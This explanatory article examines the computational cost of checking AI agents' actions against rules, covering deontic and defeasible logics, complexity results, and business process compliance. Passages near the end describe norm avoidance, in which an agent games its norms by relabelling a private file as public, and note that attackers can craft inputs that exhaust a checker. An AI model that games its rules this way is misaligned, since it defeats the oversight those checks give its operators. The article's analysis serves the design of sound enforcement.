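# The computational cost of checking every action against every applicable rule

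## What does it take to check an action against every applicable rule?

Compliance checking means testing a proposed action against the rules that govern it. Banks do this when they screen payments, and operating systems do it when a program tries to open a file. Developers of AI agents (language models that can use software tools) now put similar checks between the model and its tools. A rule, often called a norm in the research literature, requires, forbids or permits an action under stated conditions. It is applicable when those conditions hold for the proposed action in the current situation. A component called the checker receives the action and allows, blocks or changes it. The check is inline if the action has to wait for the result.

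A check is exhaustive if it reaches the verdict that testing every rule would give, whether or not the checker tests each one. Checking can become too slow as the number of rules grows, but a thousand simple rules can take less computation than one difficult rule. The difference usually depends on what information the checker needs before it can apply them.

### Four steps for one email

Suppose a software agent at an insurance company is about to email a customer's file to an outside address. The checker intercepts the request, which contains only a recipient, some text and an attachment.

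The checker first has to find out whether the address belongs to the customer, whether the customer consented to the disclosure, and whether the attachment includes medical records, because the request doesn't contain these facts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which tests an enforcement system called FORGE on simulated customer-service work, shows two sources of such facts. Its airline rules use facts from the conversation, such as a user's reason for cancelling a flight. Its retail rules use the state of the system, which FORGE tracks from one call to the next and which includes facts such as an order's original payment method. Checking the email requires both sources, since the consent may be in a chat and the customer's address in a database.

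Next the checker finds the applicable rules. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) represents a norm as five items: its type (obligation or prohibition), the action that triggers it, the action it requires or forbids, a deadline counted from the end of the trigger, and a penalty for violation. For example, one of the insurer's rules might prohibit emailing the file for 30 days after the customer withdraws consent, with a penalty of 10 points. If this customer never withdrew consent, the rule does not apply. The simplest checker tests the trigger of every rule it has to find the ones that apply.

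The third step is to evaluate the rules that apply. Checking a ban on unencrypted attachments takes a couple of comparisons, while checking a ban on disclosing more than the customer needs requires reading the file. If nothing can override a prohibition, the checker can block the email as soon as it finds one violation, but it has to check every applicable rule before allowing the email. Compliant actions, hopefully the great majority, therefore take the most computation to check.

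Finally, the checker must resolve conflicts between rules. A privacy rule may forbid sending the file while a rule about customers' access requests requires the company to send it this month. One remedy is a fixed order of precedence. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, some safety denials come before ordinary rule evaluation, and a broad permission should not override a restriction on the particular task. The runtime then allows the action, denies it or prompts for confirmation.

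Precedence yields a verdict but doesn't make the rules consistent. If the checker blocks the email because privacy ranks higher, the company still breaks the rule about access requests. Shams and colleagues allow for such violations by treating norms as soft constraints with penalties. In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Building a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks violates a norm and carries a 5-point penalty, but the survivors' camp that needs the shelter is worth 18 points, so the best plan may include the violation. A checker that treats every rule as a hard constraint can't make this trade-off, and in a real conflict it needs a tie-break or a person to decide.

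### The cost of a check

A simple model is enough to show where the time goes. For a proposed action *a*, let *F*(*a*) be the time it takes to gather the facts, *R* the set of rules that the checker tests, and *c<sub>r</sub>*(*a*) the time it takes to test rule *r*. Then the time for the whole check, one rule after another, is

$$T(a) = F(a) + \sum_{r \in R} c_r(a)$$

The model counts fact lookups outside the sum because one lookup can serve many rules. It has no separate term for finding the applicable rules because the simple checker finds them by testing each rule. It also omits conflict resolution, which takes little time when a fixed order of precedence settles conflicts.

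As a made-up example, suppose a system checks an action against 1,000 rules, one at a time. If each rule takes 1 microsecond, the check takes 1 millisecond. If each rule takes half a second, as it might when a language model has to judge it, the check takes 500 seconds, or over 8 minutes. If the system uses the 1-microsecond rules but also needs 20 milliseconds to fetch the customer's consent record, the check takes 21 milliseconds, only 1 of which is spent on the rules. Doubling the number of rules would then increase the total to just 22 milliseconds.

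Published figures span a similar range. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, gives microseconds to low milliseconds for simple tests that run inside the agent's own process, and tens of milliseconds for tests that must first retrieve information. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds per decision under its whole default policy. That average covers only nine test cases, so it is weak evidence about the slowest decisions in real use. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a single call to a language-model judge took 1.2 seconds on average, more than twice the invented half-second.

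"Cost" can mean three things here. Latency is the delay the check adds to one action. Throughput is the number of actions the checker can clear in a given time. Total machine time is the time a check uses, added up across all the machines that share the work. Running checks in parallel reduces latency but leaves throughput and total machine time roughly unchanged.

If the 1,000 half-second rules from the earlier example are split across 100 machines, ten to each, the latency of checking an email falls from 500 seconds to 5. The check still takes 500 machine-seconds, and the company still pays for all of them. Using 100 machines raises throughput to one email every 5 seconds, but the rate would be the same if each machine checked whole emails on its own, at 500 seconds per email.

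Even with unlimited machines, parallel checking can't produce a verdict until the facts are available and the slowest test has finished. The more tests there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow. Suppose that 1 in 100 calls to the language model takes 5 seconds instead of half a second, and that the delays are independent. With 1,000 calls in parallel, the chance that none of them is slow is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Almost every email would therefore take the full 5 seconds to check, even though 99 per cent of the calls finish in half a second.

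### Sorting rules by what they need

Because tests vary so much in how much computation they need, it helps to sort rules by what the checker needs to apply them. All five kinds of rules can apply to the same email.

| What the rule needs | Example for the customer's file | What the checker must have |
|---|---|---|
| One event | Never email files to an address outside the approved list. | The request and the list |
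| Content of the action | No attachment may contain a bank account number. | The opened file |
| History | Send a file only after a supervisor has approved this version. | A record of earlier events |
| Possible future | Do not send a file that the company could not recall if the customer withdrew consent. | A model of what can happen next |
| Judgement of meaning | Disclose no more than the customer's request calls for. | An interpretation of the request and the file |

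The best evidence on how common each kind is for AI agents comes from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied the plain-language instruction files that software projects write to tell coding agents about the project and how to behave in it. The sample covers 84 instruction files from 64 popular public repositories as they stood on 23 May 2026. Of the 2,116 separate statements in these files, 1,361 (about 64 per cent) were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest were description.

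Of the 1,361 policies, 29 per cent could be checked from a single event, such as "Never push to main directly." Another 38 per cent required inspecting content, such as a preference for one programming keyword over another. A further 16 per cent depended on several events, such as the instruction to run the full test suite before committing a change, and 17 per cent depended only on a judgement of meaning, such as the instruction always to explain one's reasoning first. Rules about several events were a minority everywhere, but 81 per cent of the repositories had at least one.

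These shares are based on labels assigned by language models, which human annotators found correct in a sample of 100 statements. Each policy was assigned to the first category that fitted. If the categories ran in the order in which the paper lists them, a rule that needs both file contents and history would count under content, and the 16 per cent would be an underestimate. The study had no category for rules that depend on the possible future, so it doesn't show how common they are. Coding projects are also a narrow sample. An insurer's rule book would presumably have a different mix, probably with more rules that depend on consent and approval.

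Checking an action against a rule often requires facts that the rule doesn't state. Zheng and colleagues examined the 1,127 policies whose violation a system could observe (all except those about meaning alone) and found that 73.6 per cent didn't contain enough information to be applied. For example, a checker can't apply "Run the full test suite" without knowing which command runs the tests. Such information was missing from 95 per cent of the policies about several events and 58 per cent of those about content.

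In the cost model, supplying this missing context counts as fact gathering, and the effort depends on which of two kinds is missing. For 64.2 per cent of the observable policies it was project context, which changes slowly, so someone can fill it in once and reuse it for every later action. Zheng and colleagues had an AI agent do this for the 607 policies that concern one or more system events, turning each into a precise rule for about 3 cents. Another 9.4 per cent needed task context that nobody can work out in advance: what the user asked for this time, or whether anyone gave approval.

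The number of rules seems to matter little by comparison. The largest rule set that Zheng and colleagues mention for a single repository has 66 policies, and their enforcement system slowed whole workloads by at most 8.4 per cent with 100 rules active.

### Worst-case growth

Each test so far has taken a fixed amount of time, but for some questions the time grows steeply with the size of the input. If a checker has to consider every combination of *n* unknown yes-or-no facts, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. At a microsecond each, 30 unknowns take about 18 minutes, and 60 take more than 36,000 years. Complexity theory studies this kind of growth. It usually measures the worst case, which is the number of steps an algorithm needs on the hardest input of each size. It also groups yes-or-no problems into classes, four of which matter for rules.

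A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Checking whether an email breaks any rule is in P if the checker has all the facts and each rule is a list of conditions to compare with them.

NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is deciding whether any combination of choices satisfies all the rules when the agent can still choose the recipient, the file format, the redactions and the time of sending. Finding such a combination may take a long search, but checking a proposed one is easy. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) compares this to a Sudoku, which can be painful to solve but takes seconds to verify.

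coNP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short proof. Suppose that the choices are fixed but 60 facts about the recipient are unknown, and the question is whether the email complies however they turn out. A single bad combination refutes it. A "yes" has no such shortcut in general, because it is a claim about all the combinations at once.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the agent can stay within the rules over the next *n* messages, whatever the customer replies. As in a board game with a fixed number of moves, the agent needs a good answer to every reply, then to every reply to that answer, and so on. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP.

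The P versus NP problem is whether P and NP are the same class. It was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they do at 96 per cent, just after AI systems had proved a related algebraic conjecture.

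Running times can't be inferred from these classes, as a recent result about 3-SAT shows. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. It is among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would give one for all the others. Theorists had built many results on the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that the time for 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2<sup>*cn*</sup>, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed number above zero. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. This is a large change in theory, but it makes no difference to anyone with a formula to solve. Szeider calculated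 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Conversely, problems that are very hard in the worst case are often easy in practice. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that good tools can now solve, or approximate well, many practical instances of the hardest problems in NP. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces written specifications on AI agents, uses a solver of this general type that reaches its decisions in 0.27 seconds. The slow part is the language model that translates the specification.

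A worst-case result describes the hardest input of each size and doesn't measure how often such inputs occur. Rules that people write for a purpose tend to be far more orderly, since most mention only a few facts and few of them interact. This is less reassuring when an attacker can shape the input, because an attacker who wants the insurer's checker to run out of time has every reason to look for the hard cases.

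## Which ways of writing rules can be checked quickly, and which cannot?

The insurer could write its ban on disclosing medical records as a line in a list, a database rule or a formula of logic. The ban would mean the same in each form, but the computation needed to reason with it would differ, because a richer language also allows rules whose consequences are much harder to work out. Many of these languages come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, in which O*p* means "*p* is obligatory". In the simplest systems, *p* is forbidden when not-*p* is obligatory, and permitted when it is not forbidden.

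The table lists the main languages from easiest to hardest to check, each with the question that its complexity result answers. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve it for every input.

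| Language | Question | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional defeasible logic, with or without obligations | Does this conclusion follow from these rules and facts? | Linear time |
| Datalog with a fixed policy | Does this fact follow from the policy and the database? | Polynomial in the size of the database |
| Input/output logic | Does this conditional norm follow from these norms? | coNP-complete |
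| Dyadic deontic logic (Åqvist's systems) | Is this formula true in all circumstances? | coNP-complete |
| Standard deontic logic | Are there circumstances in which this formula is true? | PSPACE-complete |
| Datalog when the policy also varies | Does this fact follow from the policy and the database? | EXPTIME-complete |
| First-order deontic logic | Is this formula true in all circumstances? | Undecidable |

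### Rules with exceptions

In defeasible logic, a rule's conclusion normally follows when its conditions hold, but contrary evidence can defeat it. A rule set contains facts, rules and a list of which rules override which. To prove a conclusion, the reasoner needs an applicable rule that supports it and, for every applicable rule against it, a stronger applicable rule that supports it. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (2001) proves that an algorithm can find everything that follows from a propositional rule set (one without variables) in time proportional to the number of symbols in the set.

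Suppose that another insurer asks for a customer's claims file. There is a duty to share the file, an exception for private data, and an exception to that exception if the customer has consented:

```
Duty:      asked      =>  share
Privacy:   private    =>  not share
Consent:   consented  =>  share

Privacy beats Duty.  Consent beats Privacy.
```

Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, treat a proved conclusion as an obligation, so proving *share* means the insurer must send the file, and proving *not share* means it must not.

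Let all three conditions hold. Maher's algorithm first rewrites the rules so that it no longer needs the list of priorities. It splits each rule in two, linked by the statement that the rule "stands", and turns each priority into a rule under which the weaker rule is beaten if the stronger one stands. Then it strikes out conditions that it has proved and deletes rules whose conditions it has shown to be unprovable. A slightly simplified run looks like this:

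| Rewritten rule | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|
| If consented, Consent stands. | Strikes the condition. No rule says that Consent is beaten, so Consent stands. |
| If Consent stands, share. | Strikes the condition. *Share* now has support. |
| If Consent stands, Privacy is beaten. | Strikes the condition. "Privacy is beaten" now has support. |
| If private, Privacy stands. | Strikes the condition. Both "Privacy stands" and "Privacy is beaten" have support, so it can prove neither. |
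| If Privacy stands, do not share. | Deletes the rule. |
| If Privacy stands, Duty is beaten. | Deletes the rule. |
| If asked, Duty stands. | Strikes the condition. No rule for "Duty is beaten" is left, so Duty stands. |
| If Duty stands, share. | Strikes the condition. *Share* has support again. |

No rule for *not share* is left, so the algorithm proves *share*. If the customer had not consented, the algorithm would have deleted the consent rule at the start. Privacy would then have remained, Duty would have been removed, and the result would have been *not share*.

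The algorithm takes linear time because it removes each of the eight conditions in the eight rewritten rules once, either alone or along with its rule. All the occurrences of a condition are in one linked list, so the algorithm can find them without searching the other rules. After each removal it makes a small, fixed number of checks, because it only compares rules for a statement with rules for its exact opposite, and those sets never change. With 1,000 rules of five conditions each, it would remove at most 5,000 conditions, whereas a method that rescanned every rule after each of 1,000 conclusions would test 5 million. Rewriting makes the rule set several times larger, and Maher reports that this slows the start of a run considerably, but the growth stays linear.

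An exception to the duty to share might forbid sharing, as Privacy does, or might only release the insurer from the duty. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) expresses this difference by adding obligations and permissions as separate kinds of conclusion. In one example, a buyer who places an order must pay, but a buyer to whom the vendor already owes the same amount is permitted not to. The permission blocks the duty to pay without creating a duty not to pay. The language also has chains of fallback duties, such as a duty to pay an invoice within seven days, or else with 5 per cent interest, or else with 10 per cent. Computing everything that is obligatory or permitted still takes linear time.

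This speed comes with limits. In the basic language, a rule's conditions can be joined only by "and", and its conclusion must be a single statement or its negation. The logic also doesn't support reasoning by cases. Suppose one rule requires encryption for private files and another requires it for files that are not private. If the checker doesn't know whether a file is private, it applies neither rule and derives no duty to encrypt, although the duty holds either way.

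When two applicable rules conflict and neither overrides the other, defeasible logic draws neither conclusion. Default logic, an older system for rules with exceptions, allows either rule to apply, so 20 independent conflicts can produce 2<sup>20</sup> outcomes, about a million. A cautious reasoner accepts only conclusions that hold in every outcome. Maher notes that checking whether a conclusion meets this test is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP), even when the default rules are very simple.

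Drawing neither conclusion when two rules conflict takes little computation, but it can cause the checker to miss violations. Governatori and colleagues describe a park that vehicles must not enter and that emergency vehicles must enter. Without a priority between the two rules, the logic derives no prohibition on emergency vehicles, so their entry counts as permitted in the weak sense that nothing forbids it. A checker that blocks only proved violations would let an emergency vehicle in only because its rules conflict. It would also release a private file without consent if somebody forgot to record that Privacy takes priority over Duty. The designer can prevent this by having the checker report conflicts instead of treating them as permission.

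Circular rules leave another gap. From the single rule "if *p*, then *p*", the logic can prove neither *p* nor that *p* is unprovable. Maher expects that a version of the logic without this gap would take quadratic time.

### Rules with variables

A check that takes linear time in the number of symbols can still be slow when the rules cover many people and files. The insurer's consent rule should apply to any customer, file and recipient, and a propositional reasoner needs a separate copy of the rule for every combination. With *m* names, a rule with *k* variables has up to *m*<sup>*k*</sup> copies, so a rule with three variables and 1,000 names has up to a billion.

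Datalog, the database language that FORGE uses for its policies, has rules of the form "if these facts hold, this other fact holds too", and the rules can contain variables. The task is to decide whether a given fact follows from the policy and the database. It is a textbook result that this takes polynomial time in the size of the database if the policy, and therefore *k*, is fixed. Doubling the number of names, for example, multiplies the copies of a three-variable rule by at most eight. If the policy is also part of the input, *k* can grow with it and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) found a similar gap in a defeasible logic meant for large rule sets, where inference takes linear time for propositional rules but exponential time for arbitrary ones.

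The polynomial result is usually the relevant one, because a checker applies one policy to many actions. It is less reassuring for a company that runs checks on policies its customers upload. A customer could submit a rule with 30 variables, by accident or on purpose, so a limit on variables per rule would be sensible.

### Missing facts and alternatives

Some questions about rules are hard to answer even when the rules are written in a language that allows quick checking. In an example from Di Florio and colleagues, the law forbids credit activities, permits them to holders of a credit licence, and forbids them again to anyone who is banned, which includes anyone insolvent. If a person is known to be insolvent, the prohibition is stable, meaning that no further fact can overturn it. The permission is not stable for someone known only to hold a licence, because they may turn out to be insolvent.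 Computing the conclusion from the known facts takes polynomial time, but deciding whether an explanation of it is stable is coNP-complete, because that requires considering facts the checker doesn't have. Certifying every possible run of a business process is likewise harder than checking one action.

Input/output logic builds some of this reasoning into the language. It represents a norm as a condition paired with what is obligatory under it, and both can combine statements in any way with "and", "or" and "not". The logic is a family of systems, and the four original ones differ in whether they allow reasoning by cases and whether one norm's output can trigger another. For each system, the main decision problem is entailment, which means deciding whether a further norm "if *B*, then *Y*" follows from a given set of norms.

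In 2017 Sun and Robaldo showed that the main decision problems of input/output logic are coNP-hard and lie no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP. According to *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025), their results showed that entailment is coNP-complete for three of the four systems. They left open the exact complexity of the fourth, which reuses outputs but doesn't reason by cases. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas closed this gap in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) by proving that entailment is coNP-complete for all four.

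For a close variant of the system that reasons by cases, Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also give a test that shows where the exponential growth comes from. The test goes through every way of splitting the given norms into a group assumed not to apply and a group assumed to apply. The new norm follows if, for every split, either *B* implies that some norm in the first group does apply, which rules out the split, or the norms in the second group together imply *Y*.

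The two encryption norms have four splits. In three of them, at least one norm applies and requires encryption. In the fourth, neither applies, which is impossible because a file is either private or not. This logic therefore implies that the file must be encrypted, a conclusion that could not be derived in defeasible logic. With 30 norms there are about a billion splits. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas translate the question into a formula of ordinary logic that is only polynomially longer, so standard solvers can search for a harmful split. The solvers may still take exponential time on the worst inputs.

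Dyadic deontic logics have an operator for conditional obligation, usually written O(*A*/*B*) and read as "*A* is obligatory given *B*". It can express duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. For example, the insurer must not disclose the file, but if it does, it must notify the customer. The best-known systems, Lennart Åqvist's, rank possible situations from better to worse. The usual problem is to check whether a formula is valid, meaning true under every such ranking. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, proved that validity in the basic system, E, is in coNP, because every invalid formula has a counterexample of polynomial size. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, proved that validity is coNP-complete in all four of Åqvist's systems.

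### Nested norms and unlimited domains

Standard deontic logic is the best-known system and one of the oldest. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) presents it as an ordinary modal logic called KD, in which a statement is obligatory if it holds in every ideal alternative to the actual situation. An extra axiom guarantees that at least one such alternative exists. Deciding whether a formula is true in some arrangement of situations, known as satisfiability, is PSPACE-complete for this logic, which is also a textbook result.

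The extra computation comes from nesting, as in "it is obligatory that it be permitted that *p*". Each permission may require a separate alternative situation, which may contain further permissions, so the structure can branch to exponential size. Exploring one branch at a time saves memory but not time. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas translate all four input/output logics into the fragment of this logic without nesting, where the required reasoning stays within coNP. Most rules for a checker also seem to need no nesting.

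Standard deontic logic also handles some ordinary rules badly. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) point out in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* that two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory. The insurer whose privacy rule conflicts with its access rule would then have a duty to do anything. Furbach and colleagues use a theorem prover to show an inconsistency in one familiar translation of four harmless sentences about a thief, including "he ought not to steal" and "if he steals, he ought to be punished". A checker built on this logic would need more computation than one built on defeasible logic and would give worse answers when rules conflict.

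First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is", ranging over any number of things. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which of its formulas are valid. A deontic logic that contains all of first-order logic is also undecidable, because a procedure for it would decide the formulas that don't mention duties. Maher describes inference in full first-order defeasible logic as recursively enumerable, so a program can eventually confirm every conclusion that follows but may run forever on one that does not. An inline check can't run indefinitely, but the insurer has a finite list of customers and files, so it can avoid the problem by using Datalog or a propositional copy of its rules.

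### A theorem prover in the agent's loop

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested whether defeasible deontic logic is practical to use while an agent acts. Their normative supervisor is a separate module for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. The test agent plays the video game Pac-Man with added norms. For example, a "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, although eating them raises its score.

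At every move, the supervisor translates the state of the game into facts, such as where the ghosts are, and the norms into defeasible rules. A theorem prover called SPINdle then derives which moves are forbidden. The supervisor removes them, and the agent picks the best of the rest. If every move breaks a norm, another component scores the moves by how much they violate the norms and recommends the least bad one. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), the supervisor needs only labels for the current state, not a model of how the game will develop.

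SPINdle computes its conclusions in linear time, but the set of rules it receives can grow faster than the number of possible actions. For each pair of actions, the translation adds a statement that doing one excludes doing the other. Pac-Man has five moves (four directions and stopping), which makes 20 statements if each order counts separately. Counted the same way, an agent with 1,000 possible tool calls would need 999,000 statements, even if its norms were no more complicated than Pac-Man's.

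The published timings come from Hatschka and colleagues, who built a rival supervisor with answer set programming, a general method in which a problem is written as rules and a solver finds the best solutions. For the vegan norms, they report an average running time of 10.1 seconds with the original supervisor and 6.7 seconds with theirs. For a "vegetarian" version, which lets Pac-Man eat one of the two ghosts, the averages are 9.8 and 6.5 seconds. These times appear to cover whole games on a laptop. If a game lasted 200 moves, 10 seconds would be about 50 milliseconds per move, which is fast enough for Pac-Man but much slower than the microsecond tests that SARC describes.

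The rival was faster even though its language has a much harder worst case, since cautious inference from such programs is coNP-hard. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logic, because the software and the encoding of the norms also differ, and it covers only tiny rule sets. Still, it suggests that for rule sets this small, the quality of the solver and the translation matters more than the complexity class.

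Neufeld's 2022 paper moves the prover into training. After the agent chooses an action, the prover checks only whether that action is forbidden, and the agent is punished if it is. An agent trained this way can act without calling the prover, so the check adds no latency, but nothing guarantees that the agent will comply in situations it has not met. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) keeps the prover in the control loop of an agent that has already been trained. This makes norms easier to change because, as Neufeld and colleagues point out, an agent that learned its norms in training must be retrained from scratch whenever someone modifies them.

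The latest system to build on this work is the pipeline in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg. It differs from the original supervisor in three main ways. Several advisers, which can represent parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, argue about whether a norm applies in the current context. People often had to write the reasons for and against applying a norm by hand, but an algorithm now extracts them from data. The thesis also deals with norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms, much as some agents learn to game their rewards.

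Norm avoidance could defeat a fast checker. In the file-sharing example, an agent that must not share private files might first relabel a file as public. The prover would then correctly find, in linear time, that Privacy doesn't apply. To catch the violation, the checker would need information about who changed the label and why.

### Does intractability rule out moral machines?

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) concludes from complexity theory that perfect moral machines are impossible, because ethical theories require an agent to solve problems, many of which would take any computer too long. The paper uses a salad bar as an example. Picking every ingredient that tastes good by itself requires checking each one only once. But good ingredients can taste terrible together, and trying every combination of 30 would take about 34 years at one salad per second. Many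 moral choices have the same structure because the value of one action depends on the others.

Stenseke finds that duty-based ethics is computationally hard even though following a rule doesn't require comparing every outcome. The difficulty has four sources: general rules, strategic situations involving other agents, the logic used to reason about duties, and the meaning of moral terms. Across duty-based, outcome-based and virtue-based ethics, most of the problems are intractable, especially if the machine has to satisfy the theory's ideal optimally. Stenseke accepts that machines can fall short of that ideal, and treats the practical question as how to trade the quality of an answer against the computation it requires.

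One reply is that these results concern the worst cases of expressive languages, and designers can choose a simpler language. Results for defeasible logic support this by showing that a language can have obligations, permissions, exceptions and fallback duties, and its rules can still be checked in linear time. A checker also has less to do than Stenseke's perfect moral machine, because it only has to apply the rules that someone wrote, which may be far from the best possible rules.

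Restricting the language doesn't always make reasoning fast. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) keep their basic logic small by allowing obligations about single statements but not about combinations of them. This avoids a well-known paradox in which the duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Satisfiability is still NP-complete, because the conditions of norms can be arbitrary formulas. When they add beliefs to the logic, choosing the action with the least serious violations reduces, under certain conditions, to weighted MaxSAT, an optimisation problem that is NP-hard but has good solvers. This is a reasonable compromise for a planner that must choose between bad options, but a language that guarantees linear-time checking is safer for an inline check with a deadline.

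The reply is convincing about logic but much less so about the other sources of difficulty Stenseke identifies. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of a duty to keep a child dry. Not splashing the child isn't enough, because the agent may also have to keep the child indoors if rain is coming, which the checker can't determine from the current facts alone. Defining a rule's terms is also difficult. Neufeld discusses a traffic rule that permits turning right at a red light if it is safe. The prover can apply this exception quickly once someone has defined "safe", for instance by ruling out any movement within a metre of another object. But safety may depend on many other conditions, and if the designer leaves out an important one, the prover will quickly approve a dangerous turn.

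## Why is it harder to certify a whole plan than a single action?

The insurer could check each step of each claim as it happens. It could also try to prove in advance that its claims procedure never breaks a rule, whichever way a claim goes. Researchers call the study of such proofs business process compliance. Proving this is much harder than checking a single action, because one procedure can unfold in millions of ways.

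A process model is a formal description of a procedure. It arranges tasks in sequence, as alternatives of which exactly one happens, or in parallel branches. Parallel branches all happen, but their tasks can interleave in any order. Each task has a list of facts it makes true or false. For example, "encrypt the file" makes "encrypted" true until another task makes it false. A run is one complete way through the model, with the tasks in the order they happen.

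The rules are usually obligations with a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. The requirement of an achievement obligation must hold at least once between the trigger and the deadline, while that of a maintenance obligation must hold the whole time. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, takes examples of both from Australia's 2012 consumer code for telecommunications. A company must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days of receiving it, which is an achievement obligation. It must also not take credit management action over a disputed amount while a complaint about that amount is unresolved, which is a maintenance obligation.

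A process model is fully compliant if every run meets all the obligations, and partially compliant if at least one run does. If an agent makes every choice in the process, partial compliance is enough, because the agent can follow a compliant run. If customers, doctors or chance determine which run occurs, the insurer needs full compliance.

### Counting the runs

Checking one completed run is easy. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, give an algorithm that goes through the run once and keeps a list of the obligations in force. After each task, it removes the achievement obligations that have been met. It reports a violation if a deadline has arrived before its achievement obligation was met, or if a maintenance requirement has failed. Then it adds any obligations that the task triggers. The running time is at most proportional to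 the product of the number of tasks, the number of obligations and the time per test. With 17 tasks, 100 obligations and a microsecond per test, that is about 1.7 milliseconds.

Now suppose that each claim goes through a medical review, a fraud check and a payment preparation in parallel, with four tasks in each branch. Twelve tasks have 12! possible orders, but the four tasks within a branch must stay in sequence, so only one in 4! = 24 orders is allowed for each branch. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models*, give the general formula for *n* branches of *m* tasks, which here yields

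$$\frac{(n \times m)!}{(m!)^n} = \frac{12!}{(4!)^3} = 34{,}650$$

If five independent yes-or-no choices follow, each leading to one of two tasks, every order can continue in 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways, which makes 1,108,800 runs of 17 tasks each. At 1.7 milliseconds per run, checking them all would take about 31 minutes. A fourth parallel branch of four tasks would lengthen each run to 21 tasks, raising the number of runs to about 2 billion and the total time to 49 days.

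Real processes can be this large. In a collection of models that the software company SAP uses to customise its business software, the average model has only 16 activities, but Colombo Tosatto and colleagues found that the model with the most runs has 17.6 billion. At the same speed, checking every run of that model would take almost a year.

### Where the difficulty enters

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues proved that deciding partial compliance is NP-complete and deciding full compliance is coNP-complete, so no method is fast on every input unless P equals NP. The large number of runs doesn't prove this by itself, since a clever method might not need to list them. The problems are in NP and coNP, respectively, because a single compliant run proves partial compliance, a single violating run disproves full compliance, and the algorithm above checks either run quickly.

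Some versions of the problem are easier. In *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2022) distinguish eight versions, depending on whether there is one obligation or several, whether obligations always apply or only when triggered, and whether their conditions are simple or expressive. A simple condition is a single fact or its negation, such as "not encrypted". An expressive condition can combine facts with "and", "or" and "not".

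| Obligations | In force | Conditions | Do all runs comply? | Does any run comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Always | Simple | P | P |
| Several | Always | Simple | P | NP-complete |
| One | Conditionally | Simple | P | Open in 2022 |
| Several | Conditionally | Simple | P | NP-complete |
| One | Always | Expressive | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Several | Always | Expressive | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
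| One | Conditionally | Expressive | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Several | Conditionally | Expressive | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

For full compliance, only the last property matters. The number of obligations makes little difference because the checker can take them one at a time. If no run breaks any of them, every run complies with them all. This doesn't work for partial compliance, because one run might notify the customer and another might get a supervisor's approval, while no run does both.

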